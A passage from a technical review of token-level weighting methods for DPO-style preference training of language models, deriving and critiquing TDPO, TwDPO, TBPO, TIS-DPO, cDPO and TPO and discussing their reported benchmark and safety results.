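DPO's single normalising term cancels, but with per-token weights each context has its own $Z_t$. The terms for contexts in a shared prefix cancel if $\beta_t$ is the same for both responses. After the responses diverge, their contexts differ, so the terms generally don't cancel.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, drop the terms and call the result an approximation. They point out that their weights are bounded and average 1 within each response, so scaling up all the weights can't inflate the error. This rules out one way the error could grow, but doesn't show that the error is small.

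It can be large. Suppose a response consists of an answer, "Yes" or "No", followed by one of two reasons, and the reference model gives each option a probability of one half. A sound reason after "Yes" earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The penalty strength is 1 for the answer and 0.5 for the reason. The chosen response is "Yes" with the sound reason, and the rejected one is "No" with either reason, so their true rewards differ by 1.

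| | $\beta_t$ | Best log-ratio, positions solved separately | Best log-ratio, positions solved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Sound reason after "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| "No" | 1 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Either reason after "No" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin without the normalising terms | | 0.28 | 1.00 |

When we solve each position separately, the margin is only 0.28, and the dropped terms make up the other 0.72. "Yes" adds nothing by itself, so it gets no credit for making the sound reason possible.

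Solving the positions together removes the problem. We work backwards from the end of the response, where the remaining value V is zero, and count the value of the next context as part of each token's reward:

$$V(c_t) = \beta_t \log \sum_{y_t} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t) \exp\!\Big( \frac{r(c_t, y_t) + V(c_{t+1})}{\beta_t} \Big)$$

The best policy then satisfies

$$\beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} = r(c_t, y_t) + V(c_{t+1}) - V(c_t)$$

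This extends the token-level argument of Rafailov and colleagues to unequal penalties. Every V has a coefficient of 1, whatever the values of $\beta_t$, so the sum over a response is $r(x, y) - V(x)$, and $V(x)$ cancels as before. Weighting the terms of DPO's original identity leaves V terms that don't cancel, whereas changing the penalty also changes V, so that they do.

The weighted loss is therefore exact if $\beta_t$ depends only on the context, meaning the prompt and the text before the token. If $\beta_t$ also depends on the token itself, the reward of a response gains an extra term at each position, equal to that token's $\beta_t$ minus the average $\beta_t$ under the best policy in that context. With β = 0.1, a token with a weight of 2 in a context where the average weight is 1 adds 0.1 to the response's reward. The weighted loss omits these terms, which can add up over hundreds of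 tokens.

### TDPO: a KL term at every position

Zeng, Liu and colleagues met the same obstacle earlier, with a single β, in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Later work takes its token-level form of the Bradley-Terry model from their method, TDPO.

They start from $Q_{\text{ref}}(c_t, y_t)$, the total reward to expect if the model writes the token $y_t$ and the reference model writes the rest. A token's advantage, $A_{\text{ref}}$, is its $Q_{\text{ref}}$ minus the average $Q_{\text{ref}}$ of the tokens that the reference model might have written there. The reward of a response equals the sum of its advantages plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the Bradley-Terry model becomes

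$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\Big( \sum_t A_{\text{ref}}(c_t^+, y_t^+) - \sum_t A_{\text{ref}}(c_t^-, y_t^-) \Big)$$

In each context, they maximise the expected advantage minus a KL penalty. The solution has the familiar form, with $Q_{\text{ref}}$ as the reward, and inverting it gives

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(c_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} + \beta \log Z(c_t)$$

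Again $Z(c_t)$ differs between the responses. But it is the same for every token in a given context, so it disappears when we subtract the average to get the advantage. The average log-ratio does not disappear. Under the reference model it equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which leaves

$$A_{\text{ref}}(c_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c_t) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid c_t) \big)$$

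Adding up the KL terms over a response gives its sequential KL divergence, $D(y)$. The resulting margin is

$$m_{\text{TDPO}} = m_{\text{DPO}} + \beta\, \big[ D(y^+) - D(y^-) \big]$$

TDPO weights all tokens equally despite its name, because every token log-ratio still has the coefficient β. The term it adds depends on the model's full distribution at each position, not just on the token in the data. This term arises because $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is computed as if the reference model finishes the response. If the best policy finishes it instead, the value terms cancel and the loss reduces to the DPO loss.

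With this margin, the loss falls when $D(y^+)$ rises, so training encourages the policy to move away from the reference model throughout the chosen response. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues made a second version, TDPO2, which blocks the gradient through $D(y^+)$. It also multiplies the difference between the two divergences by a constant α, which they set to 0.5. TDPO2 worked better in their tests, but neither change follows from the derivation.

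"Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" (2024) compared DPO with two versions of its own method, TDPO1 and TDPO2, on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. TDPO2 reached a preference accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 60.1% for TDPO1 and 59.4% for DPO. Its responses were also more varied than DPO's, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2.

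The advantage over DPO did not hold when Huang and colleagues used TDPO2 to train the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. The resulting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 37.7%, compared with 49.0% for DPO and 33.6% before preference training. On inspection, its answers to mathematics and coding questions contained more fabrications than DPO's. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because the DPO model came from an earlier study with its own search for good settings, while the TDPO2 search covered β between 0.01 and 0.1 and kept most other settings at their defaults.

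### TwDPO: weighted log-probabilities in place of probabilities

Token-weighted DPO (TwDPO) is the general loss behind AttentionPO, which fills in the weights from attention. Huang and colleagues derive it from a reinforcement-learning objective with weights $a_t$ that add up to 1 in each response:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \left[ r(x, y) - \beta |y| \sum_t a_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} \right]$$

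In the notation of the general loss, $w_t = |y|\, a_t$. Instead of solving position by position, they define a weighted log-probability for the whole response,

$$\log \tilde\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t w_t \log \pi(y_t \mid c_t)$$

and define $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the same way. The penalty is then β times $\log (\tilde\pi / \tilde\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which looks like the penalty in DPO. They carry over DPO's solution, with the tilde versions in place of the probabilities:

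$$\tilde\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\!\Big( \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} \Big)$$

$Z(x)$ cancels as in DPO, and the weighted loss follows.

The weak point in the argument for TwDPO is the solution that Huang and colleagues carry over from DPO. DPO's proof rewrites the objective as a KL divergence, which requires averaging over responses drawn from the same distribution that appears inside the logarithm. TwDPO draws responses from π but has $\tilde\pi$ inside the logarithm. Huang and colleagues show that $\tilde\pi$ can be rescaled into a proper distribution, but they concede that the mismatch remains. They therefore call their solution near-optimal and say that finding the true optimum would require dynamic programming over tokens.

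In the "Yes" and "No" example with β = 0.75, the two penalties correspond to weights of 4/3 and 2/3. The TwDPO formula gives $\beta \log Z(x) = 0.40$, but the exact constant is $V(x) = 0.42$, and no policy whose probabilities add up to one fits the value 0.40. The loss is still correct because either constant cancels between the two responses. The exact solution needs dynamic programming to calculate V backward, but training never has to do this calculation.

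This repair works only when the weights depend on the context alone. Attention weights don't meet this condition, although Huang and colleagues say that their derivation assumes nothing about where the weights come from. The model computes attention weights while reading both complete responses, so a token's weight depends on later text and on the other response. But the objective averages over single responses that the policy writes, with no second response to compare them with.

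For weights of this kind, the remaining support is an error bound. It assumes that no token weight differs from 1 by more than δ and that no token log-ratio exceeds C in size. The expected total variation distance between the near-optimal policy and the true optimum is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta C}{2}} \left( \sqrt{L_{\text{DPO}} + L_{\text{opt}}} + \sqrt{L_{\text{DPO}} + L_{\tilde\pi}} \right)$$

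where each L is the average response length under the best DPO policy, the true optimum and the near-optimal policy respectively. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions can give to any event, so it can't exceed 1.

In practice the bound is far above 1. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the largest attention weight in a chosen response averages 0.0915 and the responses average 357 tokens, so the largest token weight is about 33 and δ is about 32. If the three policies write responses of the same length, the bound drops below 1 only when C is below about 0.00002, which means training has hardly changed the model. The proof works by showing that both policies are close to DPO's, so it is informative only when the weights make almost no difference.

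### TokenRatio: a comparison at every position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, raise a more basic objection to the earlier losses. TDPO and TIS-DPO still model a preference between two complete responses and differ mainly in how they spread that one signal over the tokens. A loss of this kind can improve while the model continues to make poor choices at particular points, especially early in a long response. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), instead assumes a separate Bradley-Terry comparison at each position:

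$$P(y_t^+ \succ y_t^- \mid c_t^+, c_t^-) = \sigma\big( S(c_t^+, y_t^+) - S(c_t^-, y_t^-) \big)$$

The score S is TDPO's $Q_{\text{ref}}$ in the version called TBPO-Q and its $A_{\text{ref}}$ in TBPO-A. Substituting TDPO's formulas gives a margin for each position,

$$m_t = \beta\, \big( \rho_t^+ - \rho_t^- - \log k_t \big)$$

The correction $k_t$ accounts for the difference between the two contexts. In TBPO-Q it is the ratio of the normalising terms, $Z(c_t^-) / Z(c_t^+)$, which a small added network estimates. In TBPO-A its logarithm is the KL divergence in the rejected context minus that in the chosen context. Nguyen and colleagues call $k_t$ a weight, but it shifts the margin rather than multiplying a log-ratio, so it isn't a token weight in the sense of the general loss.

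Training matches two ratios: the odds that the rejected token is better according to the model, $R_t = e^{-m_t}$, and the same odds in the data. The mismatch is a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function h at one point and its tangent line drawn at another. The unknown odds in the data drop out of the final loss, which is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ h'(R_t) R_t - h(R_t) - h'(1/R_t) \Big]$$

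T is the length of the shorter response. One choice of h gives a logistic loss like DPO's. At the default settings, the term in brackets equals $(e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1)/4$.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises this loss reaches the optimum of TDPO's objective. The proof relies on their model of preferences, which is hard to accept as it stands. They define the probability that the chosen text beats the rejected text up to position t as the product of the probabilities at each position. With two positions and even odds at both, each response has a 25% chance of winning. The remaining 50% covers cases where each response wins one position, but an annotator would still have to pick a winner.

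The loss also treats the chosen response's token as the better one at every position up to T, even in a poor sentence. It compares the fortieth token of one response with the fortieth of the other, even if they belong to unrelated sentences. Text beyond the end of the shorter response receives no training signal. Nguyen and colleagues reply that each comparison takes the preceding text into account, and that the correction keeps a single token from accounting for the whole difference between the responses. They describe the method as a surrogate built from preferences between complete responses.

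They trained two models and averaged the scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. BPO in the table is a loss that matches the same kind of ratio for whole responses.

| Method | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Training time relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.59 | 63.82 | – |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 1.00 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 | – |
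| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 1.33 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 | 3.04 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 1.54 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 1.41 |
| TBPO with $k_t$ fixed at 1 | – | 68.37 | – |

On Llama 3, TBPO-A scored 64.08 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 79.22 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 56.05 and 74.20 for DPO. With the correction switched off, about half of the average gain over DPO remained, so both the correction and the separate comparisons seem to help. Models trained with either version of TBPO also produced shorter answers than DPO-trained models on dialogue and summarisation prompts, and their answers won more often against the reference answers. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the labels on 10% of the training pairs, TBPO's Llama averages fell to about 67.5, slightly below TDPO's score with clean labels. They did not train the other methods on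 the noisy data.

Better credit assignment is only one possible explanation for these gains. DPO's push on a pair fades as the margin grows. In TBPO at its default settings, the push at each position is proportional to $(1 + e^{-m_t})/4$, which starts at 0.5 and never falls below 0.25. With β = 0.1 and no correction, a large difference of 2 between the two log-ratios lowers this value only to 0.455. TBPO therefore keeps pushing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and a comparison at a single β can't separate this effect from that of credit assignment. The DPO baseline also used β = 0.1, five times the value that Dutulescu and colleagues found best for DPO on Olmo 3.

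### What the theory constrains

The exact derivation from a varying penalty requires the weight at each position to be set before the model generates the token there. This requirement rules out more weights than the published derivations imply.

| What the weight depends on | Example | Does the exact derivation hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Position, counted from the start | Weights that shrink by a fixed factor per token | Yes |
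| The context, read by a frozen model | The reference model's uncertainty about the next token | Yes |
| The token itself | The size of its log-ratio | No |
| The rest of the response | Weights rescaled to a fixed total or average | No |
| The other response | Attention while comparing the two | No |
| The label | Reduced weights in the rejected response only | No |

Tokens in a shared prefix must have the same weight in both responses, which also keeps the loss from directly raising or lowering the prefix's probability. Rescaling the weights within each response breaks this rule, even if the original weights satisfied it, because the scaling factor depends on later text. The weights must also stay fixed during training, because weights computed from the current policy would change the objective at every update.

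The theory doesn't cover token selection, because its solution divides by $\beta_t$ and is undefined when a token's weight is zero. As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the best policy puts all its probability on the most rewarding token, whereas a token with zero weight in the loss contributes nothing to the gradient. Dropping tokens therefore needs a separate justification, such as evidence that they carry mostly noise.

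Under the theory, all weights determined by the context are equally valid, whether they concentrate on commas or on decisive tokens. Each choice of weights defines a different objective with its own best policy, and only experiments can show which of those policies people would prefer.

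## Can two contrasting models show which tokens matter?

Several methods score a token by comparing two models, one that tends to write good responses ($\pi^+$) and one that tends to write bad ones ($\pi^-$). Both models read the prompt and the response up to that token. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give it:

$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

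A score of 0 means both models assign the token the same probability. A score of 0.7 means the good model assigns it about twice the probability that the bad one does.

If a user asks for help with a burglary, "Sorry" should score high as the first word of the answer and "Sure" should score low. After "Sure, here is", both models give harmful advice a high probability, so the advice may score close to zero. The low score then goes to the token where the response went wrong, which is what credit assignment is meant to achieve. But the score measures association rather than causation, so if good responses in the training data happen to contain more bullet points, bullet points will score high too, whether or not the annotators cared about them.

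### An ideal dataset with equal token rewards

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO* (token-level importance sampling DPO), used this score to weight tokens in DPO. Their argument starts from the training data rather than the KL penalty. They propose that in an ideal dataset, every token in the chosen responses would have the same expected reward, and every token in the rejected responses would have the same lower one. DPO's equal token weights would then be correct.

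A theorem is supposed to show what goes wrong in real data. It gives an upper bound on noise, meaning the chance that a chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. For independent token rewards, the standard bound of this kind is Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P(\text{noise}) \le \exp\!\left( -\frac{2\Delta^2}{a_+^2/n_+ + a_-^2/n_-} \right)$$

Here Δ is the expected difference between the two averages, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the lengths of the responses, and $a_+$ and $a_-$ are the widths of their token reward ranges. With 100 tokens in each response, a Δ of 0.2 and a range of width 1, the bound is 1.8%. Widening the range to 2 raises the bound to 37%.

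The argument for equal rewards is invalid because a higher upper bound on the probability of a wrong label doesn't imply more noise. The true probability can be far below the bound. For example, if one token in the chosen response is worth 1 and all other tokens in both responses are worth 0, the rewards are unequal but the label is always right.

In their conference slides, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe the theorem as showing that larger reward differences between the two responses cause more noise. But a bound of this kind shrinks as the difference grows, because a clear difference in quality is harder to mislabel. Doubling Δ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the bound from 1.8% to about 0.00001%.

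Nobody has the ideal dataset, so Liu and colleagues treat the real one as a skewed sample from it. They correct for the skew with importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. If a token makes up 10% of the ideal data in some context but 20% of the real data, each real occurrence should have a weight of 0.5.

To find the ratio, they look for the ideal distribution that stays closest to the real one. It must satisfy two constraints: its probabilities add up to one, and its expected reward has the required value. The solution is exponential in the reward:

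$$w_t = k\, e^{\mu\, r(c_t, y_t)}$$

where k and μ depend on the context. They then put this correction into the objective behind TDPO and solve for the best policy. The result is TDPO's loss with a weight on every token, so that the margin becomes

$$m = \beta \left( \sum_t w_t^+ \rho_t^+ - \sum_t w_t^- \rho_t^- \right) - \eta$$

The last term, η, is the difference between the two responses' KL divergences from the reference model, with the KL divergence at each position multiplied by the same weight.

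One step in the proof assumes that $w_t$ doesn't depend on the token at position t, but the formula defines $w_t$ using that token's reward. Like the argument from a varying penalty, the importance-sampling argument is therefore exact only for weights that the context alone determines.

### How TIS-DPO computes its weights

In practice, the contrast between two models takes the place of the unknown reward. Liu and colleagues also fix k at 1 and set μ to 1 in chosen responses and −1 in rejected ones:

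$$w_t^+ = e^{\,\text{clamp}(s_t,\, -0.5,\, 1.5)}, \qquad w_t^- = e^{-\text{clamp}(s_t,\, -0.5,\, 1.5)}$$

The clamp replaces any score below −0.5 with −0.5 and any score above 1.5 with 1.5. Importance sampling often gives a few samples very large weights, and limiting these weights is a common way to stabilise training.

With these choices, the method no longer matches the ideal dataset. The expected reward can be the same in every context only if μ varies with the context, and limiting the scores also adds bias. Giving more weight to good tokens in the chosen response and to bad tokens in the rejected one is still a reasonable rule of thumb.

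| Score $s_t$ | Weight in the chosen response | Weight in the rejected response | Net weight in a shared prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 or lower | 0.61 | 1.65 | −1.04 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| 1.5 or higher | 4.48 | 0.22 | 4.26 |

The last column shows a side effect. A token in a shared prefix has the same score in both responses, but the opposite signs of μ turn that score into different weights. With a score of 0.5, the weight is 1.65 in the chosen response and 0.61 in the rejected one, so training pushes up the probability of a token that DPO would leave alone. At the upper limit, the net push is more than four times what DPO gives a chosen token.

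The prefix can't have caused the preference in that pair, but the push may still be useful because the contrasting models have learned from the whole dataset. If both responses open with "I'm sorry, but" and one then gives harmful advice, training on other pairs may have made the good model favour such openings, since they usually begin safe responses. TIS-DPO would then strengthen refusals even where the pair provides no evidence about them. It therefore partly copies the difference between two models into a third, in addition to assigning credit within a pair.

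The limits also allow weights of up to 4.48 for chosen tokens but only 1.65 for rejected ones. If scores were spread evenly between the limits in both responses, the average weight would be 1.94 in the chosen response and 0.71 in the rejected one. TIS-DPO doesn't rescale its weights, so it can substantially change a response's total weight.

### Prompts, fine-tuning or reversed labels

Liu and colleagues built the contrasting models in three ways. The first uses one model with two prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant", and needs no training. The second uses supervised fine-tuning to train one model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. The third, which takes the most compute, trains one model with DPO on the normal preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

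The scores mean slightly different things in each case. With the fine-tuned models, a score shows how strongly a token suggests that the text comes from the chosen set. With the DPO-trained models, it has a closer connection to reward, because each model's token log-ratio is its implicit token reward divided by β. The score is the difference between two such log-ratios:

$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} - \log \frac{\pi^-(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

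The swapped labels should give rewards of the opposite sign, so the subtraction strengthens the signal. It also removes any drift that both training runs share. The method requires two extra DPO runs before the main one.

### Large safety gains and a weak control

The main experiments used LLaMA2 and Mistral, two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and two preference datasets covering helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH. After one training pass through the data with β = 0.1, the models answered harmful requests from two public collections. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled safe.

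| Method | LLaMA2, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA2, Anthropic-HH | Mistral, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral, Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| TDPO | 75.9 | 55.9 | 82.3 | 64.8 |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

The gains with trained models are large, and helpfulness didn't fall. On PKU-SafeRLHF, LLaMA2's answers to ordinary instructions received an average reward-model score of 8.0 after TIS-DPO with DPO-trained models, compared with 7.9 after DPO. GPT-4 preferred the TIS-DPO model's answers to the DPO model's 79.3% of the time.

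But some of the published figures look wrong. For LLaMA2, the prompted variant has the same safety rate, harm score, helpfulness score and MT-Bench score as TDPO on both datasets, and only the win rates against DPO differ. Eight matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, and a copying error would explain them. The two trained variants also have identical safety rates on Anthropic-HH for LLaMA2 and Mistral. The prompted variant's only clearly distinct figures are for Mistral, where it did slightly worse than DPO.

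Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results with prompts to a mismatch between the text in the dataset and the text the model would write itself. To test this, they had the model write new preference pairs under contrasting prompts. On this data, LLaMA2 reached a safety rate of 68.3% with prompted weights, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for TIS-DPO with DPO-trained models. Prompts can therefore produce useful scores when similar prompts also produced the data, but this is an easier test than scoring text from elsewhere.

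The ablation, which removes or replaces parts of the method, used LLaMA2 on PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Version of TIS-DPO | Judged safe |
|---|---|
| Full method, DPO-trained models | 96.7% |
| Without the KL term η | 95.3% |
| All weights equal to 1 | 74.9% |
| Random weights | 21% |

The weights produce almost all of the gain. But setting every weight to 1 changes both the total weight of each response and how that weight is distributed across its tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that the right tokens received the large weights.

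Random weights could have helped settle this if they had kept the same totals. Liu and colleagues say they drew them between the clamp limits. Taken literally, this means the weights ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. With a uniform draw, the average weight would be only 0.5 and a quarter of the weights would be negative, so training would push down some chosen tokens and push up some rejected ones. If they instead drew random scores and put them through the exponential formula, all the weights would be positive, but they would average 1.94 for the chosen response and 0.71 for the rejected one. Both versions would still push in DPO's direction on average, which makes a safety rate of 21% hard to explain. Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would have been a better control, because it keeps their total and spread.

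The number of training runs may also explain the gap. The two contrasting models each learn from the full dataset, and some of what they learn reaches the policy through the weights, while DPO made only one pass over the data. Training DPO for three passes, or with a smaller β, might have narrowed the gap.

GPT-4 judged a 6-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts against reference summaries. Both trained variants of TIS-DPO had higher win rates than DPO and TDPO2 at every sampling temperature tested. Liu and colleagues' plots of this training show that the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell under DPO, while the chosen reward rose under TIS-DPO.

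The curve for TIS-DPO shows the weighted reward, which can rise even when the chosen response becomes less probable, so it doesn't show that TIS-DPO prevents likelihood displacement. For example, suppose a chosen response has two tokens with weights of 4 and 0.6, and their log-probabilities change by +0.2 and −0.5. The weighted sum rises by 0.5, but the response becomes about a quarter less probable.

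The remaining evidence about individual tokens is a pair of coloured examples. For a request to use hacked customer data, the heaviest weights fell on safety-related words in the chosen response and on words promoting the scheme in the rejected one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge some noise in the estimates.

### Critical tokens in wrong solutions

Mathematics allows a more direct test, because a program can check the final answer. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took wrong solutions written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They cut each solution off after every token, had the model write 64 continuations, and counted how many reached the right answer. They defined the critical token as the first one after which none of the 64 succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% at every later token. In one solution it was the word "owed", where "paid" would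 have made a correct answer much more likely.

The analysis covered 100 wrong solutions from GSM8K and 100 from MATH, which has harder competition problems. All but one had a token that met both conditions. The cut-off is somewhat imprecise, since a true success rate of 4% would still produce 64 failures in a row about 7% of the time.

The critical token differed from the token that human annotators marked as the error in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. On MATH, it came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. A model can already be bound for a wrong answer before it writes anything false, and it can also recover from a mistake. Labelling visible errors would therefore give different token weights from labelling the tokens after which the model no longer reaches the correct answer.

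When Lin and colleagues blocked the critical token and let the model pick another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and in over 90% of cases at least one of 64 attempts did. With the critical token in place, the success rate was zero by construction. The test shows that the model could still reach a correct answer from the point just before that token. But it did not compare this with replacing some other token or restarting the problem, and 64 fresh attempts might also have solved many of the problems.

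Sampling gives the closest thing to a causal label for each token, but a single wrong solution required about 581,000 generated tokens on GSM8K and 7.6 million on MATH. Lin and colleagues therefore approximated the labels with two contrasting models. They sampled 64 solutions for each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They trained the positive model on one correct solution per problem and the negative model on wrong solutions that reached the most common wrong answers, using enough of them to account for half of all errors.

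They put the computation at 0.002% of that needed for sampling on GSM8K. They count a pass over a whole solution as equal to generating one token. Their sampling figures imply solutions of very roughly 135 tokens, so the share would be closer to 0.3% if measured in tokens, which is still a large saving.

It is less clear how well the approximation works. In the main text, Lin and colleagues illustrate the match between the contrasting models and sampling with examples such as "owed", but they don't report how often the two methods pick the same token. The 199 solutions in which they had located the critical token by sampling would have made a good test set.

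### cDPO: weighting only the rejected tokens

Their training method, cDPO, combines the two models' probabilities into a number between 0 and 1:

$$q_t = \frac{1}{Z_t}\, \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid c_t)^{1 + \kappa}}{\pi^-(y_t \mid c_t)^{\kappa}}$$

$Z_t$ makes the values for all possible next tokens sum to 1, and κ, which is set to 1, controls the strength of the contrast. A low $q_t$ indicates a critical token. Each token in the rejected solution gets the weight $1 - q_t$, and each token in the chosen solution keeps a weight of 1.

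Lin and colleagues don't weight the tokens of the chosen solution, because doing so could penalise other valid solutions and because they define critical tokens as occurring only in wrong solutions. The reduced weights are meant to limit the penalty on the correct parts of a wrong solution. As a side effect, tokens in a shared prefix have a net weight of $1 - (1 - q_t) = q_t$, so training raises their probability, especially for tokens that the positive model favours.

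The formula depends on a token's probability as well as on the contrast between the two models. When both models give a token the same probability, $q_t$ equals that probability. The table shows this for a context with only two possible next tokens, and compares the result with the weight TIS-DPO would give the same rejected token.

| Probability under the positive model | Probability under the negative model | Weight in cDPO | Weight in TIS-DPO |
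|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

A token with low probability under both models gets a weight of 0.80, even though nothing suggests that it led to the wrong answer. In the next row, where the negative model strongly favours the token, the weight is only 0.17 higher. Many harmless tokens have low probability, such as the first word of a sentence that could begin in several good ways. Since low-probability tokens already produce larger gradients in DPO, cDPO's weights increase that difference.

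Lin and colleagues trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for mathematics. They compared cDPO with supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions, TDPO, and RPO, which is DPO with an added supervised term on the chosen response. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Two DPO runs started from different models, and the table shows the one with the better averages.

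| Method | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, average of three models | MATH500, Llama 3 8B | MATH500, average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.4 | 67.0 | 16.8 | 30.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.2 | 70.1 | 17.2 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 59.7 | 71.3 | 17.0 | 30.5 |
| TDPO | 62.3 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| RPO | 67.5 | 75.4 | 18.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 67.9 | 77.2 | 19.6 | 33.4 |

Most of the improvement over DPO comes from RPO, which uses no token weights. cDPO adds an average of 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH500, a subset of 500 MATH problems, but the gain varies a lot. The DeepSeek model gained 4.0 points over RPO on GSM8K but only 0.2, or one problem, on MATH500. Lin and colleagues mark every cDPO result as significant at p < 0.005. For DeepSeek on MATH500, at least, the comparison can't be with RPO, because a one-problem difference wouldn't be significant at that level.

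The settings also favoured cDPO. Lin and colleagues doubled its learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00004 because its weights are below 1, and left the rate unchanged for the other methods. But the smaller weights apply only to the rejected solution. If the average rejected weight is 0.3, the doubled learning rate makes the early push on rejected tokens about 0.6 times as strong as in DPO, and the push on chosen tokens twice as strong.

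This imbalance could explain the training curves. On GSM8K, DPO lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected solutions, while cDPO raised the probability of chosen solutions and lowered that of rejected ones. RPO did the same, but with a smaller fall for rejected solutions. Reducing every rejected weight by the same amount and doubling the learning rate might have had much the same effect. Without that control, the results support penalising wrong solutions less strongly, but they provide little evidence about whether the penalty needs to target critical tokens.

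### One model, two images

The contrast can also come from the input. Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that aren't there, because they rely on what usually appears in text. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores each token by running the same model on the original image and on a copy with added noise. The score $s_t$ is the token's raw output score with the original image minus its raw output score with the noisy copy. A word such as "glass" should depend on the image more than "the" does.

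The method, called TPO, converts the score into a factor between 0.5 and 1.5:

$$v_t = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the chosen response} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the rejected response} \end{cases}$$

Gu and colleagues describe this as multiplying each token's probability by a reward. But DPO uses the logarithm of the probability, and multiplication inside a logarithm becomes addition outside it. Each token therefore contributes

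$$\beta \left( \rho_t + \log \frac{v_t^{\theta}}{v_t^{\text{ref}}} \right)$$

to its response's implicit reward, where the two factors come from the policy and the reference model. The token log-ratio keeps its coefficient of 1, so $v_t$ isn't a token weight. The added term instead rewards the policy for depending more on the image. Raising $s_t$ raises the factor in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one, and both changes increase the margin.

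Measurements before and after training fit this reading. Before training, nouns and adjectives in reference answers to questions from MMHal-Bench, a test for hallucinations, had an average score of 1.83, and other words averaged 0.90. After training, the averages were 5.72 and 4.87. Training raised the scores of both groups by about the same amount, so the gap between them didn't grow. At those averages, the added term is about 0.09 for a noun or adjective in a chosen response and 0.21 for another word, because nouns and adjectives start closer to the upper limit of $v_t$.

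Using raw scores leaves another loophole. Adding the same number to every token's raw score doesn't change any probability, but doing so only for the clean image raises every $s_t$. In principle, the model could lower its loss this way without relying more on the image.

The models were trained on about 5,000 preference pairs, without the human reviewers' annotations of individual errors. The table shows how often the models' answers on MMHal-Bench contained a hallucination, according to GPT-4.

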